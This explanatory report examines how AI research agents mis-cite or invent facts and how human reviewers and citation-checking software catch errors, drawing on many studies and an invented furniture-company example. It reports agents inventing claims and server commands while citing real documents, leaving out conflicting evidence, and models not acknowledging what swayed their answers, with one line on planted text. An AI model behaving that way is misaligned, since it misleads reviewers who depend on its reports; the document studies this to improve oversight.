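Most errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator: 84.7% in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes, while in MS-Agent 99% were citation mistakes.

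The tracing method probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share. It starts with the final report, works backwards and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If a researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method counts the error as the orchestrator's. The judge was also imperfect, choosing the same label as people on 76% of the 50 sentences that both classified.

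Still, the traces show how a false claim can end up with links to real articles. In one AI-Q run, a searcher summarised articles about a new US Space Force office that coordinates work between the Earth and the Moon. It added a commitment to put tracking data into shared databases, which none of the articles mentioned. A researcher repeated the commitment and attached links to the articles, and the orchestrator put it in the report. The researcher and the orchestrator had both represented their input faithfully.

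In another run, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling changes to a group of servers, including the commands, and cited the real software manual. The orchestrator kept the citation but reduced the procedure to a general statement that the feature existed. That statement would be much harder to disprove than the invented commands, which would have failed as soon as someone tried them.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the internals of a single model that writes from retrieved passages. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A neatly placed citation is therefore weak evidence that the model used that source.

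### Two simple fixes

Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. The other replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts from the pages they cited, because the extracts had far fewer mistakes.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
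|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| With the new instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |
| With original extracts | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

Each change raised recall by about five points without noticeably affecting report quality. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so chance may explain part of the gain. The new instruction reduced uncited output, the problem it targeted, from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors.

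Both changes are easy enough to try on a business agent. The furniture maker could tell its agent to leave out facts that have no source, but it should also require a list of what the agent left out. Otherwise, the agent might omit Halden's uncited claim that all 40 pallets left its yard, and the finance manager would never learn that the delivery was in dispute. Giving the final agent the original wording of the delivery note is less likely to cause such omissions. Neither change makes checking unnecessary, because about 30% of the sentences that needed a citation still lacked full support.

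## Accurate citations that still mislead

Suppose the furniture maker fixes all these errors, so that every citation in the agent's next report leads to a real passage that supports the fact beside it. The finance manager could still make a bad decision by relying on the report.

In another invented example, a carrier called Corran Freight delivers the company's furniture. The agent recommends ending that contract and moving to a rival, Swiftline, for these reasons:

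- The company can leave Corran on 30 days' notice (Corran contract, clause 14.1).
- Swiftline damages one item in 1,000 (Swiftline brochure, page 3).
- Swiftline is the most reliable furniture carrier (three trade websites).
- Swiftline guarantees next-day delivery (Swiftline terms, clause 6.1).
- Customers made 11 complaints in May about damaged furniture that Corran had delivered (complaints log).
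- Refunds were £3,000 higher in May than in April (ledger), so changing carrier will save about £36,000 a year.

The finance manager opens every source and finds each cited fact in the right place. Every line is misleading all the same.

### Old, interested and copied sources

Clause 14.1 of the 2023 contract does allow 30 days' notice. But an amendment both companies signed in 2025 raised the notice period to 90 days. The amendment is in a separate file, and nothing in the original contract shows the change. The finance manager might notice that the contract is three years old, or that Corran's recent invoices use rates that don't appear in it. Either is a reason to ask whoever manages the contract for the latest terms.

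Swiftline's brochure supports the damage figure, but Swiftline wrote it to win customers. A reviewer should be suspicious when the publisher gains from readers believing the claim, and more so when the figure comes with no dates, number of deliveries or definition of damage. A source with nothing to gain can also be wrong. For example, a purchase order with a misplaced decimal point supports the wrong price, and the reviewer may notice only because the total is ten times last month's.

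Some sources are written by AI. Rasheed and colleagues warn that AI-fabricated papers have reached Google Scholar, where other systems can find, summarise and eventually cite them as fact. Inside a company, an agent might cite a summary that another agent saved to the shared drive last month. If that summary contains an invented figure, the citation will lead to a real document that includes the figure. The file's author field may show that software created it, in which case the reviewer should open the sources the summary cites. If the summary cites none, she should treat the figure as unsupported. Sources can also contain text that someone planted to influence the agent.

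The three trade websites all rewrote one Swiftline press release, so they aren't the independent confirmation they appear to be. Their articles share an unusual phrase, appeared within days of each other, and describe no tests of their own. The finance manager should trace the claim to its earliest source and count it once. Here, that source is Swiftline again, so the three links add almost no evidence beyond the brochure.

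### Missing context and missing steps

Clause 6.1 of Swiftline's terms reads, "Swiftline guarantees next-day delivery." But clause 6.4 excludes items over 30 kg, so the guarantee doesn't cover the company's 45 kg dining tables. Strong words such as "guarantees" or "all" and quotations that start or stop partway through a sentence are reasons to keep reading. A precise locator can make exclusions easier to miss, because it takes the reviewer straight to one sentence. For a decisive claim, she should read the whole section.

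The complaints log is accurate too, but the agent left out a warehouse report on the same 11 complaints. The report found that the company's own staff had packed nine of the items without corner guards. The finance manager might notice that every citation supports the same conclusion, or that the execution record lists a file the agent opened but never cited. The agent may well have found the report, because search tools match documents by topic and, as Rasheed and colleagues explain, don't distinguish a document that supports a claim from one that refutes it.

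An agent may also decide that a conflicting document isn't credible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Sonnet saw documents making an opposing claim and failed to report about one in three of them as written. When it reasoned before answering, it often treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment. Doubting a source can be sensible, but the reviewer needs to know that the source exists.

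The £36,000 saving appears in none of the cited documents. The agent multiplied one month's extra refunds by 12, assuming that Corran caused all of them, that May was a typical month and that Swiftline would damage nothing. The agent's own reasoning begins at the word "so". If the extra refunds are spread evenly over the 11 complaints, the two items with proper packaging account for about £545 of the £3,000. The saving would then be at most about £6,500 a year, even if the other assumptions hold.

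### DeepTRACE and one-sided answers

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, measures how often AI systems leave out one side of a question. It also measures seven other features of the answers, based on problems people reported in an earlier user study.

The study tested AI search engines and deep research systems on 303 questions through their public websites, and the results date from 27 August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

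Software split each answer into statements and fetched the pages it listed as sources. It then built two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources supported it, with a language model as the judge. These are the eight measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Debate answers that lack either a statement for or a statement against |
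| Overconfident answer | One-sided answers in the most confident of five grades of language |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help answer the question |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to cover every supported statement |
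| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of all supporting links between sources and statements that the answer cites |

In the paper's worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of which point to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4 ÷ 7 = 57%. There are ten possible pairings of a statement with a listed source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so citation thoroughness is 4 ÷ 10 = 40%.

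Source necessity would fall by the same amount whether three trade websites or three independent tests supported the same claim about Swiftline, so a reviewer can't use it to tell whether sources share an origin.

These are the main results:

| System | One-sided debate answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You.com search | 51.6% | 30.8% | 68.3% | 24.4% |
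| Bing search | 48.7% | 23.1% | 65.8% | 20.5% |
| Perplexity search | 83.4% | 31.6% | 49.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 90.4% | 47.0% | 39.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5 search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| You.com ARI | 0% | 62.9% | 39.3% | 96.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
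| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |

GPT-5 deep research had the most accurate citations, yet more than half of its debate answers gave only one side. A cautious tone didn't indicate balance either, since Copilot Think Deeper gave one-sided answers to 94.8% of the debate questions and none of those answers counted as overconfident.

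The measure of one-sidedness is lenient, because an answer needs only one opposing sentence to pass. However, the debate questions request arguments for one side, so a one-sided answer is partly a result of following the question. For example, the researchers got mostly arguments for a ban from GPT-5 deep research when they asked why we should ban bottled water, and mostly arguments against one when they asked why we should not.

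A business request can have the same slant. If someone asked the agent "Why should we leave Corran?", the finance manager should expect reasons to leave. She can ask "Why should we stay with Corran?" and compare the evidence in the two answers.

The figures need some caution. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40 to 80%, but their tables include lower values for GPT-5 search and You.com ARI. They also mention nine systems, but the tables show 11, and they give Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% in the text and 50.3% in the table. For GPT-5 deep research and You.com ARI, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The two shares have different denominators, so this total looks like an error.

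The judge's decisions on support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human decisions in 100 test cases. The companies have probably changed these products since August 2025, so the table isn't a reliable current ranking for buyers.

### Support and use

A citation may support a claim without showing where the agent got it. Suppose an agent writes "VAT on Corran's charges is 20%" and cites a Corran invoice that shows that rate. The agent may have taken the rate from the invoice, or it may have taken it from its training data and then picked a document that agreed. A reviewer can't tell which from the sentence and the citation, because they would look the same in both cases.

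Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped to cause the statement. They use the term *post-rationalisation* for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits. Citations added after the answer can't be faithful in this sense, however well they support the claim.

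To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They used questions from real users that Wikipedia pages could answer, and gave the model five passages for each. The test worked like this:

1. The model wrote an answer with citations.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
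3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited that document for the phrase.

Adding two words to the end of a document about something else doesn't make it evidence about penguins. If the model cites that document, the researchers infer that the model is matching words instead of relying on its content.

The phrase reappeared in 63 to 70% of the new answers. When the researchers had added it to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of those cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

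The paper's summary reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but the researchers altered documents to provoke this behaviour, so 57% isn't the rate in ordinary use. The planted phrase also does appear in the altered document, so a model told to cite its sources could be following that instruction too literally. The test is good evidence that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but weaker evidence that the model had answered from memory.

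### Later tests

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with four sets of questions. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still available.

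This happened for 9 to 15% of cited sentences on the three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. On questions from the source Wallat and colleagues had used, the rate was 14%, while they had found 57% for the same kind of document. The two studies used different models and different citation rules. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the real source, whereas Command R+, the model in Wallat and colleagues' study, could cite several documents at once and add another.

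Khan and Bhuyan also compared each result with a run without the planted words. This comparison matters most for documents that the model already cites for something else. If researchers count a citation anywhere in the answer, such a document scores 100% before they plant anything. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the planted claim, the rate was 11 to 20%.

Three search agents trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers, did no better. One was slightly worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points, but the agents worked from fixed passages and couldn't search.

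In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether a model had used its sources. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and its sources, replaced it with a false one throughout the sources, and asked the question again. A model that gave the new number had used the sources, and one that repeated the old number had relied on memory.

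Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. When the date was moved by only two to five years, the rates for the two models tested were 4.6% and 8.5%. Larger changes raised the rates, probably because the models rejected implausible dates. That can be good judgement, so the figures partly measure resistance to false information.

The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100% of the claims they made from memory. After the researchers changed 1977 to 1952 in every passage about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, one model still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages. A reviewer who opened them would see the mismatch. In ordinary use, though, the passage usually matches the model's memory, so comparing the claim with the passage can't show which of the two the model used.

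In about a quarter of cases, the largest model gave the number from the altered passages but added a warning that the source looked wrong, which is more useful to a reviewer than the number alone.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for a cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then swapped parts of the model's internal calculations between the two runs. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in it. This fits the planted-phrase results, although the main analysis used short questions with one document each.

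A document can also influence an answer without being cited, so a list of citations isn't a complete list of influences. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed sources one at a time and regenerated the answer each time. In their worked example, removing one cited source had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited sources changed the output. The number seven means little, because their method sets its threshold so that about half the sources count as influential.

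All these experiments used open-weight models, most of them small. The evidence on newer commercial models is less direct. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from what they had learned in training when the supplied documents were noisy. It bases this on low scores for whether the documents supported the answers, but those scores can't establish what the models used.

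### When it matters what the model used

For a single decision, the finance manager can usually ignore how the agent reached a claim. If she has read the current amendment and it sets 90 days' notice, it doesn't matter whether the agent read it before answering or guessed correctly. People also look up references for answers they already remember, and those references are no worse as evidence.

How the agent reached its answer matters more when a reviewer treats its agreement as independent evidence. Suppose the operations manager mentioned in his request that he thought Corran was careless, and the agent concluded the same. The agent's conclusion adds evidence only if it would have reached it without his comment; otherwise, it repeats his opinion with citations added.

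The agent's own account is not a reliable guide to whether the opinion in the request influenced its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models questions that came with a suggested answer. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged it in only 1 to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71%, but also did so in 65% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. The test used suggestions from users, not cited documents, but it supports a simple check in which the finance manager removes the opinion and runs the request again.

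Knowing whether an agent used the source it cites matters most because it helps a reviewer predict the agent's next error. Suppose an agent reports payment terms for 50 suppliers, 45 of which allow 30 days. If it always answers "30 days" and cites the payment clause, it will be right about those 45 and wrong about the other five. A reviewer who checked ten contracts at random would have about a 31% chance of finding no errors. If she found none, she might let the agent handle the rest without review.

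This risk is greater for common facts such as tax rates and standard terms than for the amount on invoice 2207, which no model could have learned in training. Abbas and colleagues found this pattern in one model. 13.2% of its claims came from memory where it could give the right number without any documents, compared with 2.9% where it couldn't.

Before reducing supervision, the company could test the agent by changing "30 days" to "45 days" throughout copies of a few contracts and asking for the payment terms again. If the agent still answers 30 days, it isn't relying on the clause it cites. The new figure should be plausible, because the agent would be right to question a payment term of 900 days.

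## How people use citations when they review AI answers

A citation to the wrong clause does little harm if the finance manager opens it and sees the mistake. But researchers have found that people don't often look at the citations in AI answers.

### How often people open citations

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people from an online research panel each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers' software showed them with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants saw "valid" citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others saw random ones, left over from earlier participants' questions. Each citation was a small number that showed its web address when the participant hovered over it.

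Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.77%. A check means only that the mouse passed over a citation number and the address appeared, so some of the 193 may have been accidental. Among people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one, but the mouse is also more likely to pass over one of five numbers by accident.

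In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) also recorded clicks. They had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judge whether the answers were accurate. They gave the students no instructions about references. The rates of hovering over and clicking references were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5.

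A study of twelve students is too small to rank the systems, and the researchers call it preliminary. But these students were asked to judge accuracy, which gave them more reason to open the sources than most users have.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), most of 1,000 US users of AI said they verify its answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting the sources. That may well be true, since 42% of the people who saw citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked at least one. They still left about nine answers in ten unchecked. A company that asks its reviewers whether they check citations could therefore get a truthful "yes" and learn little about how often they check.

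### Trust in citations that nobody opened

Ding and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was too small to distinguish from chance.

The gain from having citations is small too, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. It may also be less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats the 3,040 ratings as independent. Each person gave about ten, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

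According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the full results are less clear. In the main analysis, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points ahead of none. The researchers didn't test whether that remainder differs from zero. Their only direct comparison was between answers without citations, which averaged 7.73, and answers whose random citations the participant had checked, which averaged 7.55. That difference wasn't significant.

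Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, and there is no good evidence that they trusted them more than answers with no citations. The first result is slightly puzzling because most participants never checked the citations and so never saw the addresses. The few who did may account for the difference.

People who checked an answer tended to trust it less. The abstract describes this as trust falling when people checked, but doubt could equally have led them to check. The researchers' theory favors the second explanation because it treats monitoring as a sign of distrust.

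Ding and colleagues expected people who had found a random citation to trust the next few answers less, but found no significant change. This result, though smaller, is more worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to learn from experience. If the finance manager opened a citation for a timber invoice and found an unrelated page, she ought to become suspicious of the agent's other citations. The participants apparently didn't become more suspicious, but few of them ever checked citations, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

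### Votes for badly cited answers

Some larger studies show which answers people prefer, and so whether bad citations count against an answer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where anyone could ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and vote for the better one. They collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific research and collected more than 20,000 votes.

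Both teams used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each system from its wins and losses. They then added features of the answers, such as the number of citations, to see whether these helped predict the winner:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + *c* × difference in the feature)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. A positive coefficient *c* means that answers with more of the feature tended to win. If two systems are equally strong and one answer has one more unit of the feature, a coefficient of 0.29 raises that answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%, while a coefficient of −0.154 lowers it to about 46%.

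| Feature of the answer | Miroyan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | See above |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The two studies may use different scales, so the direction of each association is a better guide than its size. On the public site, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. The researchers looked at some of the irrelevant cases and found sources only loosely related to the claim and claims that differed slightly from the source, which a voter would have noticed only by reading the cited page.

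Researchers voting on scientific answers, by contrast, tended to favor answers with more supporting citations and vote against those with more irrelevant or contradicting ones. This difference is harder to interpret because the analysis grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together, and the penalty might come mostly from citations that contradicted the claim.

### Why the votes differed

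The two sites had very different voters. The public site's were 11,650 self-selected users from 136 countries. They asked about anything from sports news to shopping, and only about a fifth of their questions were simple factual ones. For the scientific site's first phase, Zhao and colleagues used 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed papers, and gave them an hour's training. When a second expert from a similar field judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the first expert 82% of the time.

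A researcher also knows the field, so she may recognise a cited paper and remember, without opening it, that it found something else. Similarly, the finance manager may already know that Halden's supply contract contains no discount, but she is less able to catch such an error with a supplier she has never dealt with.

The answers also differed between the two studies. In the scientific study, both systems received the same 30 extracts from papers and wrote plain text in a similar format, which left fewer superficial differences to influence the vote. On the public site, each system did its own searching, so an answer with more citations may also have contained more information. Voters there could have liked the extra content and ignored the citations. Both studies found correlations in votes on whole answers, so neither proves that citations influenced anyone's vote. Both also used software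 to judge whether the citations supported the claims, and the public site's study did this for only about 800 conversations.

The sources that public voters favoured are another reason not to read a vote as a judgement of reliability. Answers that cited technical forums, community blogs and social media did slightly better, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's long, general articles often suited the question badly, especially when someone wanted the latest news. It is reasonable to prefer sources that suit the question, but that doesn't make a social media post good evidence.

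Hou and colleagues later reanalysed 12,249 of the scientific votes, so their results aren't independent confirmation. They found that people preferred answers with a wider variety of sources but fewer citations overall. Zhao and colleagues had found a slight preference for more citations in votes from the same site. Both results can be true because Hou and colleagues compared answers with equal variety. Among such answers, extra citations probably add clutter by repeating sources already cited.

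The study also covered 169 comparisons from another collection, ResearchQA, judged by PhD-level annotators. Answers lost votes when the numbered citations in the text didn't match the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by about ten percentage points. Four language models judging the same pairs didn't penalise mismatches as strongly, which matters when developers train models on preferences from automated judges.

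This is evidence that people penalise visible defects. A reader can see that citation 7 has no entry in the list without opening any source. The finance manager would probably also notice a reference to "document 9" in a list of eight documents, but she would have to read delivery note 881 to notice that it records 38 pallets instead of 40.

### Whole documents, passages and explanations

If people rarely open sources, a company can put the evidence in front of them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They had 162 members of the US public, 54 for each, check information that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. The system extracted five items per article, such as where a study took place, which technology it used and what it found.

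The AI system's original answers were all correct. To create errors, the researchers told the same model to write plausible but wrong answers, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland. They edited these so that length and style wouldn't reveal which answers were wrong. On average, 30% of the answers each person saw were wrong.

Each group had one kind of evidence:

- **The whole document.** Participants could scroll through and search the full article.
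- **Three passages.** Software picked the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer and the name of the item.
- **An explanation.** A language model read the article and wrote a short explanation of the answer. Participants couldn't see the article itself.

The researchers told participants in the explanation group that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed that model to justify why the answer was appropriate. For some wrong answers, the model explained why the answer was incorrect anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. For the other wrong answers, participants read a defence of the answer that they believed was a check.

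| Result | Whole document | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Confidence in own judgement, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
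| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy hardly differed, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The number of errors caught is a much better measure of a review, because 70% of the answers were right and someone who accepted them all unread would have scored 70%. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would choose explanations, because they were fastest.

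Irons and colleagues show that number only in a graph, but the other averages imply it. If exactly 30% of the answers are wrong, then:

Share of errors caught = (0.3 + accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6

For the explanation group, this gives (0.3 + 0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6 = 0.405, so they caught about 41% of the wrong answers. The researchers' own tests confirm that this group caught significantly fewer errors than either of the others. People in this group were still just as confident as everyone else.

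Suppose reviewers at the furniture maker performed the same way on 200 claims, 60 of them wrong:

| Evidence | Time | Errors missed | Right claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 2.5 hours | 16 | 13 |
| Three passages | 1.8 hours | 12 | 22 |
| Explanation | 1.4 hours | 36 | 3 |

Missing an error can cost the company the payment, whereas rejecting a correct claim means someone has to check it again. Passages therefore seem the best choice for a routine check, even though they caused the most false alarms. Explanations would save about 25 minutes compared with passages but would let through three times as many errors.

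Trust may explain part of this. Participants' trust in the system that produced the answers rose, but they trusted the explanations themselves no more than other groups trusted the documents or passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accept more answers come to believe the system is more accurate and then examine the next answer less critically.

### Where passages fall short

The explanation condition was a harsh test, because a small model wrote the explanations and was told to defend the answer. A stronger model told to look for errors might help people catch more mistakes. Still, an agent that explains its own recommendation does much the same job as the model in the experiment. If the agent writes "The payment is due because Halden delivered the full order", the finance manager shouldn't treat that justification as a second opinion.

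Whether people saw passages, explanations or the whole document made no clear difference to their accuracy on short answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the whole document were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with passages, although that gap could be due to chance. A summary may draw on paragraphs from all over an article, so three paragraphs may not be enough to check it.

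Irons and colleagues also cite Butcher et al. (2024), who found that extracts made people faster but more likely to miss key information. Software that matches words could, for example, find Swiftline's next-day guarantee and leave out the clause that excludes the dining tables. Every wrong answer in the experiment conflicted with the article, so the experiment can't show how well passages work when a claim is accurate but misleading.

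The experiment also excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened enough of the evidence, so its results describe only people who looked at the evidence and don't show how many would do so on their own. Displaying the passage beside the claim would therefore be better than hiding it behind a link. For summaries and decisive claims, the reviewer also needs a link to the whole document.

An explanation may still be useful if it gives both sides. Irons and colleagues point to research in which a model argues for and against a claim, which may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. For the Halden payment, the agent would show the finance manager that the invoice lists 40 pallets and the delivery note lists 38, then let the manager decide.

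### Sources and confidence labels

Other experiments have tested the effect of including sources in a chatbot's answer. Warren and colleagues summarise one by Kim et al. (2025), a different team from the one behind LEDGER. When an AI answer came with sources, people were more confident in their own answers and seemed to find the AI more credible. People who verified the sources became better at telling when they could rely on the AI, though they still relied on it too much at times.

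If a company adds citations to an agent's output and changes nothing else, its reviewers may become more confident without getting better at finding errors. The presence of sources is enough to raise confidence, but reviewers have to use them to find errors. The same summary mentions research in which people often ignored sources behind links, and other research in which they engaged more with evidence built into the page, such as in a section that opens below the answer. Both findings fit the case for showing passages directly.

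In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 participants an AI answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of several indicators or with none. Some indicators showed confidence as a label or a percentage, and others gave information about sources. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated both again.

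The indicators had a small effect on people's first ratings, but the effect disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the indicator.

The finance manager rarely gets that second stage. She may learn that a payment was wrong only months after approving it, when an auditor or supplier tells her. She usually acts on her first impression, so even a small effect on that impression could matter over thousands of approvals.

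A confidence figure can also discourage checking. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young AI users, who disagreed about what such a figure means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Eight young people can't represent all users, but any company that plans to show "95% confident" beside a payment should first ask its reviewers what they think the number means.

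### From paid volunteers to a finance manager

None of these studies observed professionals approving real decisions. Most participants were members of the public who lost nothing if they were wrong. Irons and colleagues paid theirs $12 an hour and note that professional data reviewers, who would be more motivated and know the documents better, might be less inclined to accept an explanation. The researchers who voted on scientific answers were the closest to professional reviewers, and their votes suggest that expertise helps. But they were choosing the better of two answers and would not be held responsible for acting on it.

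Being responsible for citations doesn't guarantee that lawyers check them, as the false citations in *Ayinde* and from Sullivan & Cromwell showed. Those cases became public because the checks failed, so they don't show how often lawyers check properly.

An accounts department also differs from the experiment by Irons and colleagues in ways that could make errors harder to catch. Participants knew that their only task was to judge correctness, and they had only 15 answers to judge, nearly a third of which were wrong. A finance manager might see one error in 100 payments while a queue of suppliers waits for their money, and after 99 good recommendations she has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. However, she can call the warehouse to check, which participants could not do.

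The comparisons between kinds of evidence are therefore more likely to carry over than the rates. It is reasonable to expect that finance staff, too, will miss more errors when they read the agent's justification instead of the source, but it would be unwise to assume that they check 9.77% of citations or catch 81% of errors with passages.

The furniture maker can measure its own rates. Its software can log which citations reviewers open, though a reviewer may open a document without reading it. A better test would copy the design that Irons and colleagues used. The company would put known errors into a batch of old payments, give some reviewers links and others passages, and count the errors each group catches. With only 20 errors in the batch, a difference of one or two between the groups could easily be chance. If either group missed half the errors, the company would know not to rely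 on that kind of review to stop a wrong payment.

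## Checking citations with software

Reviewers don't open most citations, but a citation checker can open all of them. This software judges whether each cited source supports the claim. If each of the furniture maker's 200 daily payments comes with five claims, the software can check all 1,000 before the finance manager starts work and give her a short list of doubtful ones. She then needs to know how many unsupported claims the checker missed.

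### From an output to a list of flags

Suppose the agent writes, "Halden delivered all 40 pallets. The company therefore owes £18,400", and cites delivery note 881 and invoice 2207. A typical checker works like this:

1. Split the output into claims. Here there are two, one about the delivery and one about the debt.
2. Match each claim to its citations.
3. Fetch the cited documents, in the version the agent read.
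4. Find the passage that bears on the claim, such as "38 pallets received".
5. Judge whether the passage supports the claim.
6. Report the verdict with a reason, such as "The note records 38 pallets, not 40".

Each claim has to make sense by itself, because the checker may see it without the rest of the output. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from 14 test sets and discarded about 42% because a model judged the statement ambiguous or impossible to verify without its context. One discarded statement was "This is not considered overpopulation."

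The first step, splitting an answer into claims, can also drop a claim, which then never gets flagged. *GANDR* (2026) describes a checker for legal answers. In its test, human annotators labelled only the claims the software had already split off, so the test couldn't detect dropped claims.

For the fifth step, many checkers give a language model the claim, the source and written instructions. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* has the model check whether the facts, numbers and dates in the claim appear in the source, and whether anything contradicts them. The model returns 1 or 0 with a reason. In one test case, the claim calls a Taylor series a finite sum but cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the page passes for relevance but fails for support.

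The instructions in *InsightRAG* (2026) add a label for partial support and require the strongest passage with its page number, or the closest passage if nothing supports the claim. A reviewer can then go straight to the page. But the paper's reported support rate combines full and partial support, so it doesn't show how many claims had only partial support.

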